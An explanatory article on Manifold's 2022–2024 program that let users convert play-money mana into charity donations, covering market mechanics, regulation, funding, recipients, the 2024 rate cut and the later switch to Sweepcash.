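# Manifold's charity donation program and the real value of its play money

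## How play money was made convertible into donations

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events. Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded it in December 2021, according to the wiki article *Manifold (prediction market)*. Users bet in mana, a currency they cannot cash in for dollars. Between May 2022 and May 2024, however, they could give up mana to have the company donate to a charity they picked, at a rate of one dollar per 100 mana. The founders hoped this program, launched as Manifold for Good, would give people a reason to bet carefully while keeping the site clear of American rules on betting for money.

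### Prediction markets and mana

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so anyone can read a share's price as a probability. An early version of Manifold's website gave the example of two people who disagree about an election. One bets $70 that the Democrats will win, the other bets $30 that they will not, and the winner takes the $100. Their stakes imply a 70% chance of a Democratic win. A third person who thinks 70% is too high can bet against the Democrats, which lowers the price.

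Any Manifold user could open a market and later judge its outcome, whereas elsewhere a small staff usually decided what people could bet on. Users could ask about their own lives, such as whether they would enjoy moving to Miami, as well as about public events such as elections. The founders had no background in prediction markets when they pitched the idea to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which gave them a grant. They built the site in two months, and in February 2022 Manifold announced its official launch on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with money and careers.

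New users started with free mana. Manifold's *Community FAQ* (2022) puts the amount at 1,000, while the EA Forum wiki entry *Manifold Markets* gives 500. Users could win more from other bettors, earn commission on markets they created, or buy mana at 100 to the dollar.

### One bet, step by step

Bettors on Manifold can trade with a program called an automated market maker, so they don't need to find someone to take the other side. The program holds reserves of YES shares, which each pay one mana if the event happens, and NO shares, which each pay one mana if it does not. It sets prices by what economists call the constant product rule. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), a study built on a large field experiment on the site, gives the formulas. If the reserves are y YES shares and n NO shares, the price of YES is n/(n + y).

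Suppose the program holds 1,000 of each, so that the price is 50%, and a trader spends 100 mana on YES.

1. The program turns the 100 mana into 100 YES and 100 NO shares. This costs nobody anything, because a YES and a NO together always pay exactly one mana. Both reserves now stand at 1,100.
2. The program then hands over enough YES shares to bring the product of the two reserves back to its old value of 1,000,000. The YES reserve must fall to 1,000,000/1,100, or about 909, so the trader receives about 191 shares. For a stake of x, the general formula is q = x(n + x + y)/(n + x).
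3. The new price is 1,100/(1,100 + 909), or about 55%.

If the event happens, the trader receives about 191 mana, a profit of 91 mana, which the charity program would have converted into a $0.91 donation. If it doesn't, the trader loses the 100 mana, which could have become a $1 donation. The trader paid about 52.4% per share on average, so the bet makes sense only if they think the event is more likely than that.

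The example leaves out the commission to the market's creator, which the trader would have paid from the stake. It would have been about 4.5 mana under the 2022 schedule in Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*. The example also assumes a fairly deep pool. A market in 2022 opened with only its creator's fee of 100 mana in reserve. In such a market, the same bet would have moved the price from 50% to 80% and bought only 150 shares. Manifold's version of the rule adds a weight that lets a market open at a price other than 50%. For a market that opens at 50%, it reduces to the formula above.

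### Why the site could not pay cash

The obstacle to paying winners in dollars was the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets. In November 2012 the CFTC (2012) sued the Irish site Intrade for letting American customers trade options on events outside any registered exchange. The immediate result was that Intrade barred its American customers from real-money markets, as The Regulatory Review's *Crackdown Forces Intrade to Drop Americans* (2012) reported, though Manifold later cited Intrade as a site that the regulator had shut down.

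A more recent warning came on 3 January 2022, weeks after Manifold's founding, when the CFTC (2022) ordered Polymarket, a site that ran on cryptocurrency, to pay $1.4 million and wind down every market that broke the rules. The regulator held that Polymarket's contracts were swaps, which only a registered exchange may offer. In a note on the case, the law firm Proskauer explained that the legal term "swap" covers most financial contracts in which value changes hands depending on whether an event occurs.

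Play money kept Manifold out of all this, and the founders saw other advantages in it. In the February launch post, James Grugett wrote that it let newcomers start without pulling out a credit card, and that the team thought it "just as fun and predictive" as real money. The company's position had changed by May, when the founders admitted that one of the most common criticisms they heard was that nobody had a reason to care about a fake currency.

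### The charity prediction market

The blogger Sam Harsimony proposed a remedy in his essay *Charity prediction markets*. In a charity prediction market, people bet something of real value, but all proceeds must go to charity. The market works like any other, except that a trader who cashes out chooses a charity from a list and the operator sends the money there. Harsimony thought such a market might avoid the laws that restrict ordinary ones, since nobody takes money home.

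Harsimony raised two objections to his own idea. The first was that donations may give people less incentive to be accurate than cash does, and he suggested that donors could hire good forecasters on commission to bet for them. The second, which worried him more, was that Democrats and Republicans might bet on an election to send the winnings to charities the other side hates, and their donations would cancel out. He proposed addressing this with private bets and donations, a fairly apolitical list of charities, and a neutral way of settling outcomes. Manifold adopted an approved list of charities but not the other proposals. From June 2022 anyone could see a user's trades on the user's profile, and market creators continued to judge their own questions.

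In March 2022 the founders, with Harsimony as a consultant, asked the Future Fund for $1 million to $2 million to try charity prediction markets. The fund, which made grants with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, later gave $500,000 for the charity program. *Predicting for Good* (Austin and harsimony, 2022), the application as published on the EA Forum, credits Harsimony with inventing the charity prediction market. One reader, Brendon Wong, replied that he had considered a project in the same area in 2020 and that this mechanism was one of several he had weighed.

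The applicants' primary argument was that people could legally bet something they valued. On the law they cited no ruling and no legal opinion, and where Harsimony's essay had said "might", the application said flatly that such markets were consistent with financial regulations. The point in their favour is that the money never returns to the bettor. Against it stands the breadth of the word "swap", since the power to direct dollars to a cause of one's choice is arguably a thing of value. Nor was charity the only legal route. Wong pointed out that the CFTC had already permitted Kalshi to run a real-money exchange, though when he looked into the cost and complexity of doing the same he found both high. (The law has kept moving: the CFTC approved a new rule on event contracts on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated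 Activities* (2026).)

A trader who reviewed the site in Bayesian Investor's *Manifold Markets* (2024) thought the right to donate was too unattractive for most people to treat mana as anything but play money. Rasooly and Rozzi are more hopeful that users would value the stakes, because many were interested in effective altruism and may have valued donating a dollar nearly as much as keeping it.

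The applicants also likened their market to a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and draw one winner, with odds in proportion to what each put in, to decide where the whole pool goes. On average, donors direct as much money as they contributed, but only the winner needs to spend time studying charities. The comparison is only partial, because a lottery produces one sum large enough to justify careful research, whereas bets like the one above produce about a dollar each. Entering a lottery also takes no effort, while a bettor has to study the question before betting. The applicants hoped that, unlike a lottery, their market would give more money to people who are often right about the future, and that these people would also choose better charities, but they offered no evidence that they would.

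The third argument concerned risk. One of the applicants wrote that he would rather have a sure $5,000 for himself than a coin flip between nothing and $10,000, because the second $5,000 would add less to his life than the first. If the money was going to charity, he did not mind which he got, since the causes could use every dollar about equally well. This difference also affects market prices. In the earlier pool of 1,000 YES and 1,000 NO shares, ignoring the fee, consider a trader with 1,000 mana who puts the chance at 60%. If her satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her balance, as Rasooly and Rozzi assume in their simulations, she does best to stake about 106 mana, which moves the price to 55%. If each mana counts the same to her, she stakes about 225 and moves the price to 60%. Prices in a market full of donors should therefore reflect each trader's beliefs more fully, which helps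 when the trader is right and hurts when she is overconfident. This applies only to people who care about the total reaching charity. Someone who wants to climb the site's leaderboard, or to keep enough mana for the next bet, still has reason to be cautious.

The application also contained smaller arguments. Betting is fun, so people might give more than they otherwise would. Charities could also post their own questions for people to bet on. The Against Malaria Foundation, for example, might ask whether a follow-up survey would find at least 40% of its bed nets still in use after three months.

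### Yagudin's objections

Misha Yagudin, a forecaster who disclosed that he had been a Future Fund applicant and grantee, replied the next day that he was sceptical. He expected only altruists to take part, since traders could make only altruistic gains, and he expected few of them because prediction markets appeal to unusual people. He added that even donor lotteries draw few participants, despite a strong case for them. Chen, who had put his own donations into a lottery the year before, agreed that this was a warning sign for "other kinds of weird altruistic schemes", but he hoped that the element of skill would make a market more attractive than a lottery.

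Yagudin therefore also objected that if all the bettors are people who give anyway, a winning bet only moves money from one donor's charity to another's. An altruist with good judgment would do better to win money on Polymarket that was not headed for charity, and donate that. Chen conceded the point about the marginal dollar, but answered that Polymarket was hard to use and that Manifold might in time bring in charitable money from outside effective altruism. The first reply was about convenience and the second was a hope, so the objection still applied to any mana that committed donors had bought. It applied less to the free mana that every newcomer received. Whoever financed the program paid for donations of that mana, and the gain to charity depended on what the financier would otherwise have done with the money.

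Yagudin also worried that trading would take too much of altruists' attention. Prices move with every piece of news, so active traders have to keep watching or lose, and altruists have better uses for their time. Chen took this seriously. He wanted to design a way for traders to enter a probability once and collect a reward without checking back, and said this might simply be a prediction pool, in which people state probabilities and a formula combines them. Yagudin saw no need for a market, since standard scoring rules already reward honest probabilities in a pool. Chen agreed that such rules might do this even better than markets, but replied that people would still need a reason to care about the points, and he thought that problem was much harder to solve outside a market.

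### The launch of Manifold for Good

On 2 May 2022 Manifold announced that users could donate their winnings. Every 100 mana would become one dollar, the same rate at which the site sold mana, and the company would cover all processing fees. Users could choose among more than 30 charities, and anyone whose suggestion joined the list would earn at least 500 mana. The applicants had suggested in March that donors might owe no tax on their winnings, but the company told users they would not get a tax deduction for their donations because Manifold was a for-profit business.

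The founders' application to the Future Fund had proposed a $10,000 matching pool, to be divided by quadratic funding, a formula that favours charities with many small donors over those with a few large ones. The May launch announcement offered no matching but invited partners to fund some. Harsimony and Sinclair Chen, another consultant named in the application, had led the program's development.

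Manifold compared the program to a charity bingo night, where people pay more than they otherwise would because they enjoy the game. It promised the 100-to-1 rate only "through the month of May" and asked users to treat the program as an experiment to gauge demand. In late June, Manifold (2022) was still quoting that rate in the user guide, under the heading "Its Value", next to a statement that mana could not be converted to real money.

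## Who paid, which charities gained, and what a mana was worth

### The grant and the mana sales

Most of the money for the charity program came from a $500,000 Future Fund grant. The fund approved it around April 2022, as Chen recalled in *What happened to impact markets?* (2026), and a new nonprofit, Manifold for Charity Inc., received the money so that traders could donate their winnings. The nonprofit later became Manifund, which makes grants to charitable projects. Manifold remained a separate for-profit company and received an investment through the Future Fund's regranting program. Manifold had also received $200,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund concerned largely with risks from AI. The founders had set aside $50,000 of that for charity markets, according to Austin and harsimony.

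The application had asked for money to match users' donations, but in practice the grant paid for the donations themselves.

The nonprofit already had the money when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Grantable's *Manifold for Charity Inc*, a summary of the nonprofit's tax filings, lists 2022 revenue of exactly $500,000 and year-end assets of $462,761. In mid-2023 Chen still included the $500,000 in a list of funding he posted on Manifold. Creditors of a bankrupt company can sometimes reclaim its recent gifts, but the nonprofit's 2024 accounts, which Siviq reproduces, show no debt of that kind. The only liability at the end of that year was $157,508 in an escrow account. These records do not suggest a repayment in the second half of 2023, but they do not rule one out.

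Mana sales brought in much less. In spring 2024 Manifold told users that it had sold about $130,000 of mana since its founding. But in a letter to investors the previous December, it had reported sales of $142,000 in a single year to more than 1,700 customers, or about $84 each (Manifold, 2023). Refunds or a different way of counting might explain the discrepancy.

### How much reached charity

Users had raised $316,000 by 16 May 2024, according to Rasooly and Rozzi. The last day on which 100 mana still produced a dollar was 15 May. A few weeks earlier, Manifold had said it was on track to pay out more than $500,000, most of it from the grant.

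Later donations cannot account for the difference. In April Chen valued all outstanding mana at roughly $1.2 million, or about 120 million mana at the old rate. At the new rate of 1,000 mana to the dollar, donating all of it would have added only $120,000, bringing the total to about $436,000. Either the company expected more donations than it got, or the $316,000 figure omits some donations.

GiveWell, which recommends charities working mainly on global health, runs the fund that received the most from Manifold's users. Yet the nonprofit's 2024 tax filing does not list GiveWell as a recipient, and the grants it does list add up exactly to the $1,577,660 that the nonprofit reported giving to American organisations. The money that users gave to GiveWell that spring presumably reached it some other way.

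If $316,000 is right, the program took two years to raise less than a third of its one-year target of $1 million. The applicants had also hoped that users would donate $10,000 in a first round of about a month, and they thought $100 million a year might be possible in about three years. It is unclear whether the program reached $10,000 in the first month. The nonprofit spent $37,239 in 2022, but it passed donations on only once a quarter, so some of that year's gifts may appear in the next year's accounts.

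In late 2023, Manifold (2023) described the median month's donations as "well below $5,000". Donations averaged about $13,000 a month over two years, so most of the money probably came in a few very large months, including the rush to donate in spring 2024.

The applicants had also wanted 10,000 users to take part within a year. Rasooly and Rozzi put the site's active users at around 10,000 in December 2023, but many of them may never have donated. Another goal was for users to be "vocally upset" if the program stopped. Some users were vocally upset in April 2024, when the company announced that mana would soon buy a tenth as much.

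The sum looks more respectable compared with other forecasting sites. Metaculus, where people state probabilities instead of trading, reported that its users donated $21,966 of their prize winnings between January 2023 and August 2025. However, Metaculus users could have kept that money, while Manifold users could turn mana into dollars only by donating it.

### The recipients

Manifold's own donation pages give the clearest figures for individual charities. The *Long-Term Future Fund* page lists 44 gifts totaling about $20,000. The list may be incomplete and may include later gifts in sweepcash, a second currency that Manifold introduced in September 2024. If the total is roughly right, the fund got back about a tenth of what it had granted to Manifold. The user who opened the market *Will OpenPhil think it's better to spend mana creating EA prediction markets* described the fund as one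 of the program's largest recipients.

Two gifts, of $9,500 and $5,900, make up more than three quarters of the fund's total, while half of the 44 gifts were under $30. Wild Animal Initiative, which studies the welfare of wild animals, shows a similar pattern. Three gifts supplied about $2,200 of the $3,044 it raised from 28 supporters, according to Manifold's *Wild Animal Initiative* page. A few people with large balances therefore directed much more of the money than the many who gave a few dollars.

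The Long-Term Future Fund was the main recipient working on AI risk, though it also made grants on pandemics and other catastrophic risks. It has since closed, and its operator has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and the Foresight Institute, which supports work on ambitious technologies, also cover AI among other fields. Foresight raised only $103, from three supporters, according to Manifold's *Foresight Institute* page. The amounts received by Rethink Priorities, the Against Malaria Foundation and The Humane League, which campaigns for farmed animals, are uncertain. On the available figures, AI risk received roughly 6% of the $316,000, plus whatever share of Rethink Priorities' money went to its AI work.

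The 2024 tax filing also shows a $106,000 payment for the Long-Term Future Fund. The filing does not connect this payment with mana, and by then the nonprofit was making many grants unrelated to the prediction market, so the payment can't be counted as a mana donation.

Many of the dollars went to GiveWell's fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which employ professional grantmakers to decide where donations should go. The traders' own judgment about charities therefore played a smaller part than the applicants had envisaged when they hoped that good forecasters would also be good at choosing charities.

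### What 100 mana was worth to different people

100 mana could be worth less than a dollar to a user, even though Manifold sold it for a dollar and would donate a dollar to charity in exchange for it. Users could either donate their mana or keep betting with it. Suppose a user would give up d dollars of their own cash to have one more dollar reach a charity on the list, and that having another 100 mana to bet with is worth g dollars to them. Then 100 mana is worth the larger of d and g to them, but never more than one dollar, because they could always buy another 100 mana at that price.

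For someone who gives to charity anyway, d could be close to 1. A donor with a fixed target for the year can donate 100 mana and give one dollar less in cash, which makes the mana almost as good as money. But charities then receive no more from him than they would have without the program. They gain only if he donates the mana on top of his usual giving. In *My Donations 2023*, Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifold user who reported an income of $45,000 for that year, listed $29,004 in donations. Of this, $11,000 came from mana, including $5,000 to the Shrimp Welfare Project. He did not say whether the mana replaced cash donations or added to them.

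For a user with no interest in giving, d is zero and only the betting matters. Such a user might still have valued 100 mana at a full dollar if they would otherwise have bought more, but any mana beyond what they would ever bet was worth nothing to them. Several people in the 2024 discussions mentioned users like this, and one explained that some had never cashed out because they didn't want to donate, which was the only way to do so.

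Buying mana to donate it made little sense. A person who paid $100 for 10,000 mana and donated it at once gave charity the same amount as a direct gift of $100, but got no tax deduction. Buyers must therefore have wanted to bet or to support the site. Their dollars also did not pay for the donations while the grant lasted. When a reader asked in November 2022 where the money came from, Manifold answered that it had a grant for this and could otherwise use the proceeds of mana sales.

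Most mana had cost its holders nothing. Even if all the mana Manifold had ever sold was still in circulation in April 2024, it would have made up only about a ninth of the $1.2 million worth in circulation. Chen explained that the company had printed mana freely for bonuses and subsidies, to keep people engaged. Free mana could do everything purchased mana could, so a newcomer with 1,000 free mana could direct $10 to charity. But a user who could easily collect another 100 mana in bonuses had no reason to value 100 mana at a dollar.

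One commenter was not very concerned that people might be unable to donate mana they had mostly been given, but thought that customers who had paid cash for it deserved the same protection as bank depositors.

### Whether the donations were counterfactual

A donation is counterfactual if the money would not have gone to charity otherwise. In 2022 Yagudin doubted that donations through charity prediction markets would be counterfactual, since altruists would mostly be winning each other's donations. By 2024 people knew who was paying, and the doubt took a new form. In *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, Henri Thunberg (2024) urged readers to donate their mana but added a footnote on whether doing so would make a difference.

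1. The Future Fund's grant paid for the donations.
2. The fund had given the money for the charity program, so Manifold could not spend it on running the business.
3. If a user did not donate their mana, the money would therefore go to some charity in the end.
4. So the user chose which charity received the money, but did not increase the total.

Chen confirmed that the donations had come out of the grant, which he listed in 2023 as money for the charity program. It is less certain that unspent money would reach charity anyway, and Thunberg called this only likely. Still, a nonprofit held the money, and by 2024 it was giving grants to many other projects, so it had obvious charitable uses for anything left over.

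Even if the argument is right, the donations can still do some good. If a user thinks one charity does twice as much good per dollar as whatever the money would otherwise have supported, then by that estimate, redirecting $100 to it does as much good as giving it $50 of new money. If the alternative is just as good, redirecting the money achieves nothing. Thunberg thought choosing a charity was worth the 30 seconds it took, at least for people with mana they never planned to use.

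Chen replied under Thunberg's post that he did think of mana donations as counterfactual, because the idea had been for Manifold to pay for them once the $500,000 grant was gone. On this view, every donation used up some of the grant, so a dollar donated in 2022 would eventually cost Manifold a dollar that would otherwise have gone into the business.

The company's behavior gives some support to this. When Manifold announced in late 2023 that it would cap donations at $10,000 a month, it said that open-ended donations made it hard to plan for future expenses, which would have been an odd concern if it expected the grant to cover everything. In the same announcement, Manifold said it had no legal duty to continue the program but acknowledged a "profound informal obligation" to users who had earned mana in order to donate it. In April 2024 the company announced the tenfold cut in the donation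 rate, and Chen estimated a chance of about 70% that the program would end after the next round of payments.

Chen's argument therefore depends on the company having had to keep its promise, which may never have happened. If users donated $316,000 in all, the grant covered the full amount with $184,000 left over. Users who donated in 2022 could reasonably have expected their gifts to give charities money they would not otherwise have received, but in that case they would have been wrong.

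Chen also mentioned that he had taken his $100,000 salary in mana. This is good evidence that he believed in the program, since he could have had cash. But mana was worth most to people who already gave a lot, and in the 2022 application he had described donations as his biggest expense after taxes and rent. His choice is much weaker evidence that charities gained. If he donated the mana and the grant paid for it, charities received money that the Future Fund had already set aside for them, while Manifold saved $100,000 in wages. Charities would have gained more if he had taken the salary in cash and donated that.

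The company's own forecast is more favorable to his case. If payouts passed $500,000, Manifold had to pay the excess itself, and that money would probably not have reached charity without the program.

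## Why the program ended

### How play money became a debt

Issuing play money costs a company almost nothing as long as nobody can exchange it for anything. Once Manifold promised to turn mana into donations, it might have to pay one cent for each mana in users' accounts, and it could not know when or whether a user would request a donation. Bets mostly moved mana between users without changing the total, while bonuses and subsidies increased it.

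Manifold had a moral but not a legal obligation to exchange mana for charitable donations, and the exchange was useful only to people who wanted to give to charity. A promise of cash would appeal to nearly everyone who held mana, and by 2024 the founders wanted to offer it.

### The cancellation of 2023

The program first came under threat in February 2023, when Manifold announced that it would end mana donations on 1 March. In the EA Forum discussion *manifold markets charity program ending march 1st*, one commenter blamed payment processors, the firms that handle card payments for online sellers. The commenter complained that these firms enforce the law in place of the government, have every incentive to be overcautious, and offer no real appeal. In a later edit, the commenter added that regulators create those incentives and would probably shut down a processor that ignored them.

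The commenter mentioned Stripe, Visa and banks, but did not establish which of them had objected, or to what. The most likely worry is gambling, since customers could buy mana by card and then bet it, and a cautious processor might treat Manifold as a betting business.

Another commenter then reported that Manifold had withdrawn the cancellation on Twitter. The payout log in Manifold's *Instructions to process* includes a round dated 20 April 2023, which confirms that donations continued.

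### The monthly cap

The next restriction was a monthly limit on donations. From 1 January 2024 users could still donate at 100 mana to the dollar, but once a month's donations exceeded $10,000 the company would halt them until the following month. Manifold (2023) gave the reason as "simpler accounting". The open-ended promise had made it hard to plan expenses, understand revenue, deal with investors and tell users what mana would be worth in the long run. For example, if a customer pays $10 for 1,000 mana and can later have $10 sent to charity, it is unclear whether the company has earned the money or is only holding it.

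The company expected the cap to have little practical effect because donations in the median month were far below it, and it hoped to raise the cap as it grew. It also encouraged users to donate as much as they liked before January and planned donation drives around Thanksgiving and Christmas.

The cap was tight for mana holders as a group, however, because it limited the company's donations to $120,000 a year. At that rate, paying out all the mana outstanding in April 2024 would have taken ten years.

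### The arithmetic of April 2024

On 23 April 2024, Manifold announced that from 1 May a dollar would be worth 1,000 mana instead of 100, for both buying and redeeming mana. Replying to Henri Thunberg's post about the change, Chen compared the $1.2 million of outstanding mana with the $1.5 million the company had in the bank. The company wanted enough cash to cover all the mana and still operate.

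Two milder changes came up in the discussion. One user asked why a cut of about 30% would not be enough, and Chen said he had first heard a proposal for 200 mana to the dollar. The options compare as follows for roughly 120 million mana.

| Mana per dollar | Value of all outstanding mana | Cash left after full backing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (old rate) | $1,200,000 | $300,000 |
| 143 (a 30% cut) | $840,000 | $660,000 |
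| 200 | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| 1,000 (new rate) | $120,000 | $1,380,000 |

The company could have covered its debt at any of these rates and still had money to spare. At the old rate, though, it would have had only $300,000 left, enough to pay three salaries like Chen's for a year. The tenfold cut freed almost all the cash for the business, which is probably the best answer to the user's question.

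Chen defended the free mana behind this debt by pointing to PayPal, which gave every new user $10 to get its network started. But PayPal gave away dollars and knew the cost at the time, whereas Manifold gave away claims that it might have to pay in dollars years later.

The company also issued new mana more slowly. According to a frequent trader who posts on the EA Forum as Manifold user, people who opened markets now had to supply the starting liquidity themselves, and the site stopped the routine loans that had let some users bet until their balances were negative. A commenter under Thunberg's post pointed out that with less free mana coming in, traders as a group could no longer expect to gain, so betting became a less promising way to raise money for charity.

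### The company's case and the users' objections

Writing for Manifold, Stephen Grugett argued that the business was not working and that real money could save it and bring prediction markets to a larger audience. To offer cash prizes, he said, the company had to treat mana as a liability, and changing the rate was the least bad way to do so. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), an outside assessment, supports his claim about the business. It described the site's growth and revenue as unimpressive and its user numbers as relatively flat.

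Grugett denied that the change was a devaluation, arguing that it left nobody financially worse off. Before the deadline, donors could give away their whole balance at the old rate, without the monthly cap. Everyone else would gain a chance to win cash, and Manifold would adjust its records of each user's profits to the new scale.

This works for a donor who heard the news in time and had mana to spare, but not for someone who had paid $100 for 10,000 mana, planning to bet with it for a year and then donate what was left. Anyone could now buy that much mana for $10, and it would produce at most $10 for charity. This was a devaluation in the ordinary sense of the word. A commenter on a post by the forum user harfe noted that the drop was slightly more than tenfold, because 1,000 mana would redeem for only $0.95 after card fees and administrative costs.

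Grugett also defended the change by arguing that users as a group had taken out far more than they had put in. The totals support this, but the users who had bought mana were not necessarily the ones who had donated most of it. He admitted that the change was "absolutely bad vibes" but said he preferred that to breaking explicit commitments or running out of money. He promised that the company would not change the redemption rate again and pointed out that anyone could check the total supply of mana on the site.

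Users objected as much to how Manifold handled the change as to the money involved. One user, who held $320 worth of mana, wrote that they would have been open to an arrangement if the company had admitted a mistake and asked for help. The user argued that Manifold's creditors were unusually forgiving, since they could join a run on the bank only by giving money to charity. But the company imposed its decision at a week's notice, which made this user more inclined to donate everything. Chen agreed that the notice was far too short.

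### Chen against his co-founders

Chen had left the company three weeks before the announcement. In his farewell post, *Will I regret leaving Manifold?*, he wrote that the product felt stuck, that the goals of more daily users and another funding round did not inspire him, and that advances in AI had left little time to build a large social network. He did not mention the exchange rate. When the change became public, however, he called it a "terrible solution" and gave himself perhaps a 15% chance of stopping it. He explained the policy to users while trying to talk his co-founders out of it.

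He mainly argued that a business needs enough cash for the claims people actually make, and Manifold's users did not redeem much. He added that few online sportsbooks keep enough cash to pay every customer at once. If claims rose, the company could sell more shares, since investors had last valued it at $40 million.

One commenter sided with the co-founders. The commenter argued that past users' behavior was a poor guide to what people would do once they could withdraw dollars, because those users had held mostly free play money and could cash out only by giving it away. The company's shares would not be much protection either, in the commenter's view, because buyers might disappear just when customers rushed to withdraw. As a test, the commenter suggested that Manifold ask a lender for a credit line, secured on its shares, that the lender could not revoke for about two years. The commenter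 reasoned that if no lender would accept the shares as security, users should not rely on them either.

For a system with cash prizes, the commenter had the stronger case, because cash would have given even users who didn't want to donate a reason to redeem their mana. Chen's reasoning fits the charity program better, because low demand and a monthly cap had already kept the debt manageable there. The founders faced a large immediate debt mainly because they wanted to move to cash.

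### Loans and the rush to donate

A week was too short for users whose mana was in long-running bets. They had to sell their shares before they could donate, often at a poor price if the market was small. In a passage that harfe quoted, Manifold offered to agree with each of these users on an amount they could donate at the old rate after their markets had resolved.

Manifold also lent mana to people with large invested balances so they could donate immediately, provided they did not sell off their positions in a disorderly way. The day after asking, one borrower received a loan equal to everything they had invested. They had to repay it by 2 January 2025 and could not sell large positions before May. The company then posted an application form, and Chen expected the company to approve any reasonable application.

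Most other users were better off donating immediately. A person with 10,000 mana could send $100 to charity and, as Thunberg noted, buy the mana back the next week for $10 at the new price. Keeping the mana made sense only for someone who valued a $100 donation at less than $10, or who thought the money would reach an equally good charity anyway.

In the week after the announcement, the number of gifts to GiveWell's fund rose more than 100-fold and their value more than 200-fold, according to Rasooly and Rozzi. They take this as a sign that users responded to the financial incentive. Some of the increase came from people who had forgotten their balances. Several commenters under Thunberg's post said they would not have known to donate without the post, including one who gave $31.23 to GiveWell and another who had only about 800 mana to spare. The company later moved the deadline from 1 May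 to 15 May.

The rush is also relevant to Chen's dispute with his co-founders. Holders who had kept their mana for months redeemed it quickly once they expected it to lose value, so the earlier calm was little guarantee against a run. However, the rush does not show that a run would have happened anyway, because the company's own announcement caused it.

### When the program formally ended

The best end date for the program as users had known it is 15 May 2024, when the old donation rate expired. Chen had said in April that the program would probably close then or at the end of May, because cash withdrawals would replace it and running it was "operationally kind of annoying". He was probably referring at least partly to the work described in the payout instructions. For each round, someone had to export the donation records, add up the amount for each charity, check the totals, make the payments,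 and carry over any unpaid amounts.

Chen promised a broader announcement if the program closed, but the closest thing to a closing notice is a payout log entry for "Final User Donations" on 7 July 2025. It follows rounds on 25 July 2024 and 6 January 2025. By the 2025 rounds, users could also donate Sweepcash, the site's second currency, and staff were instructed to include those donations along with any outstanding from earlier rounds, so these rounds don't show that mana was still redeemable.

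### Sweepcash

The new system relied on a gap in American gambling law. Most states ban gambling or require a licence for it, but companies may run sweepstakes that are free to enter. According to Astral Codex Ten, a site can sell points, add sweepstakes tokens as a bonus, and let customers gamble the tokens, then exchange their winnings for cash. To keep entry free, the online casino Chumba had to give $5 in tokens to anyone who requested them on a properly handwritten postcard.

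In June 2024, Stephen Grugett described the plan on the Complex Systems podcast episode *Betting on the future via prediction markets, with Stephen Grugett of Manifold* (2024). Staff would select markets with clear rules on important topics, and these would pay "prize points" redeemable for cash. Other markets would still use play money, so people could keep betting on things like whether their dog would jump in a puddle. He expected a few popular markets to attract most of the real-money trading anyway.

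Manifold launched sweepcash in September 2024, valuing each unit at one dollar. Users received it for verifying their identity, for visiting the site daily, or as a gift with some purchases. They could withdraw only what they won when a market resolved, in amounts of at least $25, according to Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*. The company excluded everyone outside the United States and residents of four states and Washington, D.C. It charged a 5% fee on withdrawals but waived the fee for donations to charity, according to *Manifold (prediction market)*. Users could therefore still donate, but they could now keep the money instead.

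The FAQ's rules did not let users exchange mana for Sweepcash or money, so the company needed no dollars to back the mana already in circulation. Backing that mana had been its main reason for the tenfold cut. The founders may not have foreseen this separation in April, when they still expected mana to lead to cash prizes. But keeping the two currencies separate from the start would have removed much of the need for the cut.

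Manifold ended cash betting on 28 March 2025, after about six months, having announced the decision in February. In a letter to investors, it gave two main reasons. Sweepstakes had been a way around federal restrictions on election and sports markets, but those restrictions fell away after the change of administration, which left regulated exchanges such as Kalshi better placed. More importantly, fewer people used Sweepcash than the company had hoped. Sweepcash made the site more confusing, and users associated Manifold with play money. Manifold reported that new-user conversion and activity had begun to rise after the shutdown. Now a team of three, it planned to earn its income from other businesses through a job board and sponsored forecasting tournaments, and to become the leading site for forecasts about AI.

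### What mana can do now

Chen had suggested in 2024 that something like the charity program would make sense again if cash payouts never happened. Cash payouts began and later stopped, but mana donations did not return. In June 2025 a user proposed in *Mana should go out of the system to avoid inflation (2025)* that Manifold restart the program at 2,500 mana to the dollar, to reduce the amount in circulation. Others replied that paying to promote a market already removed mana, and that abandoned accounts held much more. One complained that the purchase price had gone from 100 mana per dollar to 1,000 and back to 100. Buyers were paying the old price again but could no longer donate their mana.

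Some recent guides still describe that right as available. Osieczanek's *Manifold Markets Review*, updated for November 2026, says mana can go to approved charities. The review describes no actual donation, and the claim conflicts with the "final" payout of July 2025. It also conflicts with a user-made Manifold market on the site's next major change. That market, still active in February 2026, lists turning mana into charitable donations as something the company might introduce. The review most likely repeats an outdated description.

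Manifold's current pages present mana as play money. In *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*, a market live in November 2026, users bet mana on Anthropic's future value. Those who want to trade with real money can follow a link to a separate exchange, MNX.

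## Whether donation value improved forecasts, including forecasts about AI

Austin and harsimony wrote at the start of their application that prediction markets work best when people bet something they value. No study appears to have measured whether the charity program improved Manifold's forecasts. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of play money with cash, an experiment on how Manifold's prices recover from a disturbance, and the site's forecasting record compared with its rivals'.

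### Donations, rank and self-image

During the program, Manifold users had at least three reasons to bet well. They could donate their winnings, the site ranked them by monthly earnings, and it showed each user a calibration chart and a Brier score. A Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Joel Becker, a very successful trader quoted by Rasooly and Rozzi, called doing well on the site "somewhat of a badge of honour" and named charitable giving as another important motive.

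Manifold could have tested the effect of donations by choosing half its markets at random and letting users donate only what they won in those, while still counting winnings from every market toward the rankings. There is no sign that it ran such a trial. If prices had been more accurate in the chosen half, the donations would have been the cause, but the trial would have exaggerated their benefit if traders had moved their effort there from the other half.

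The donations at stake in a typical market were small. The 817 markets that Rasooly and Rozzi studied averaged 1,879 mana in trading volume and 27 traders, or about 70 mana per trader, worth 70 cents to charity. They left out markets where moving the price by five percentage points would have cost more than 200 mana, so the site's largest markets had more at stake. Still, 70 cents is a weak reason to spend an hour researching a question. The rush to donate in 2024 showed that users cared about the value of their mana, but it didn't show that they had forecast more carefully to earn it.

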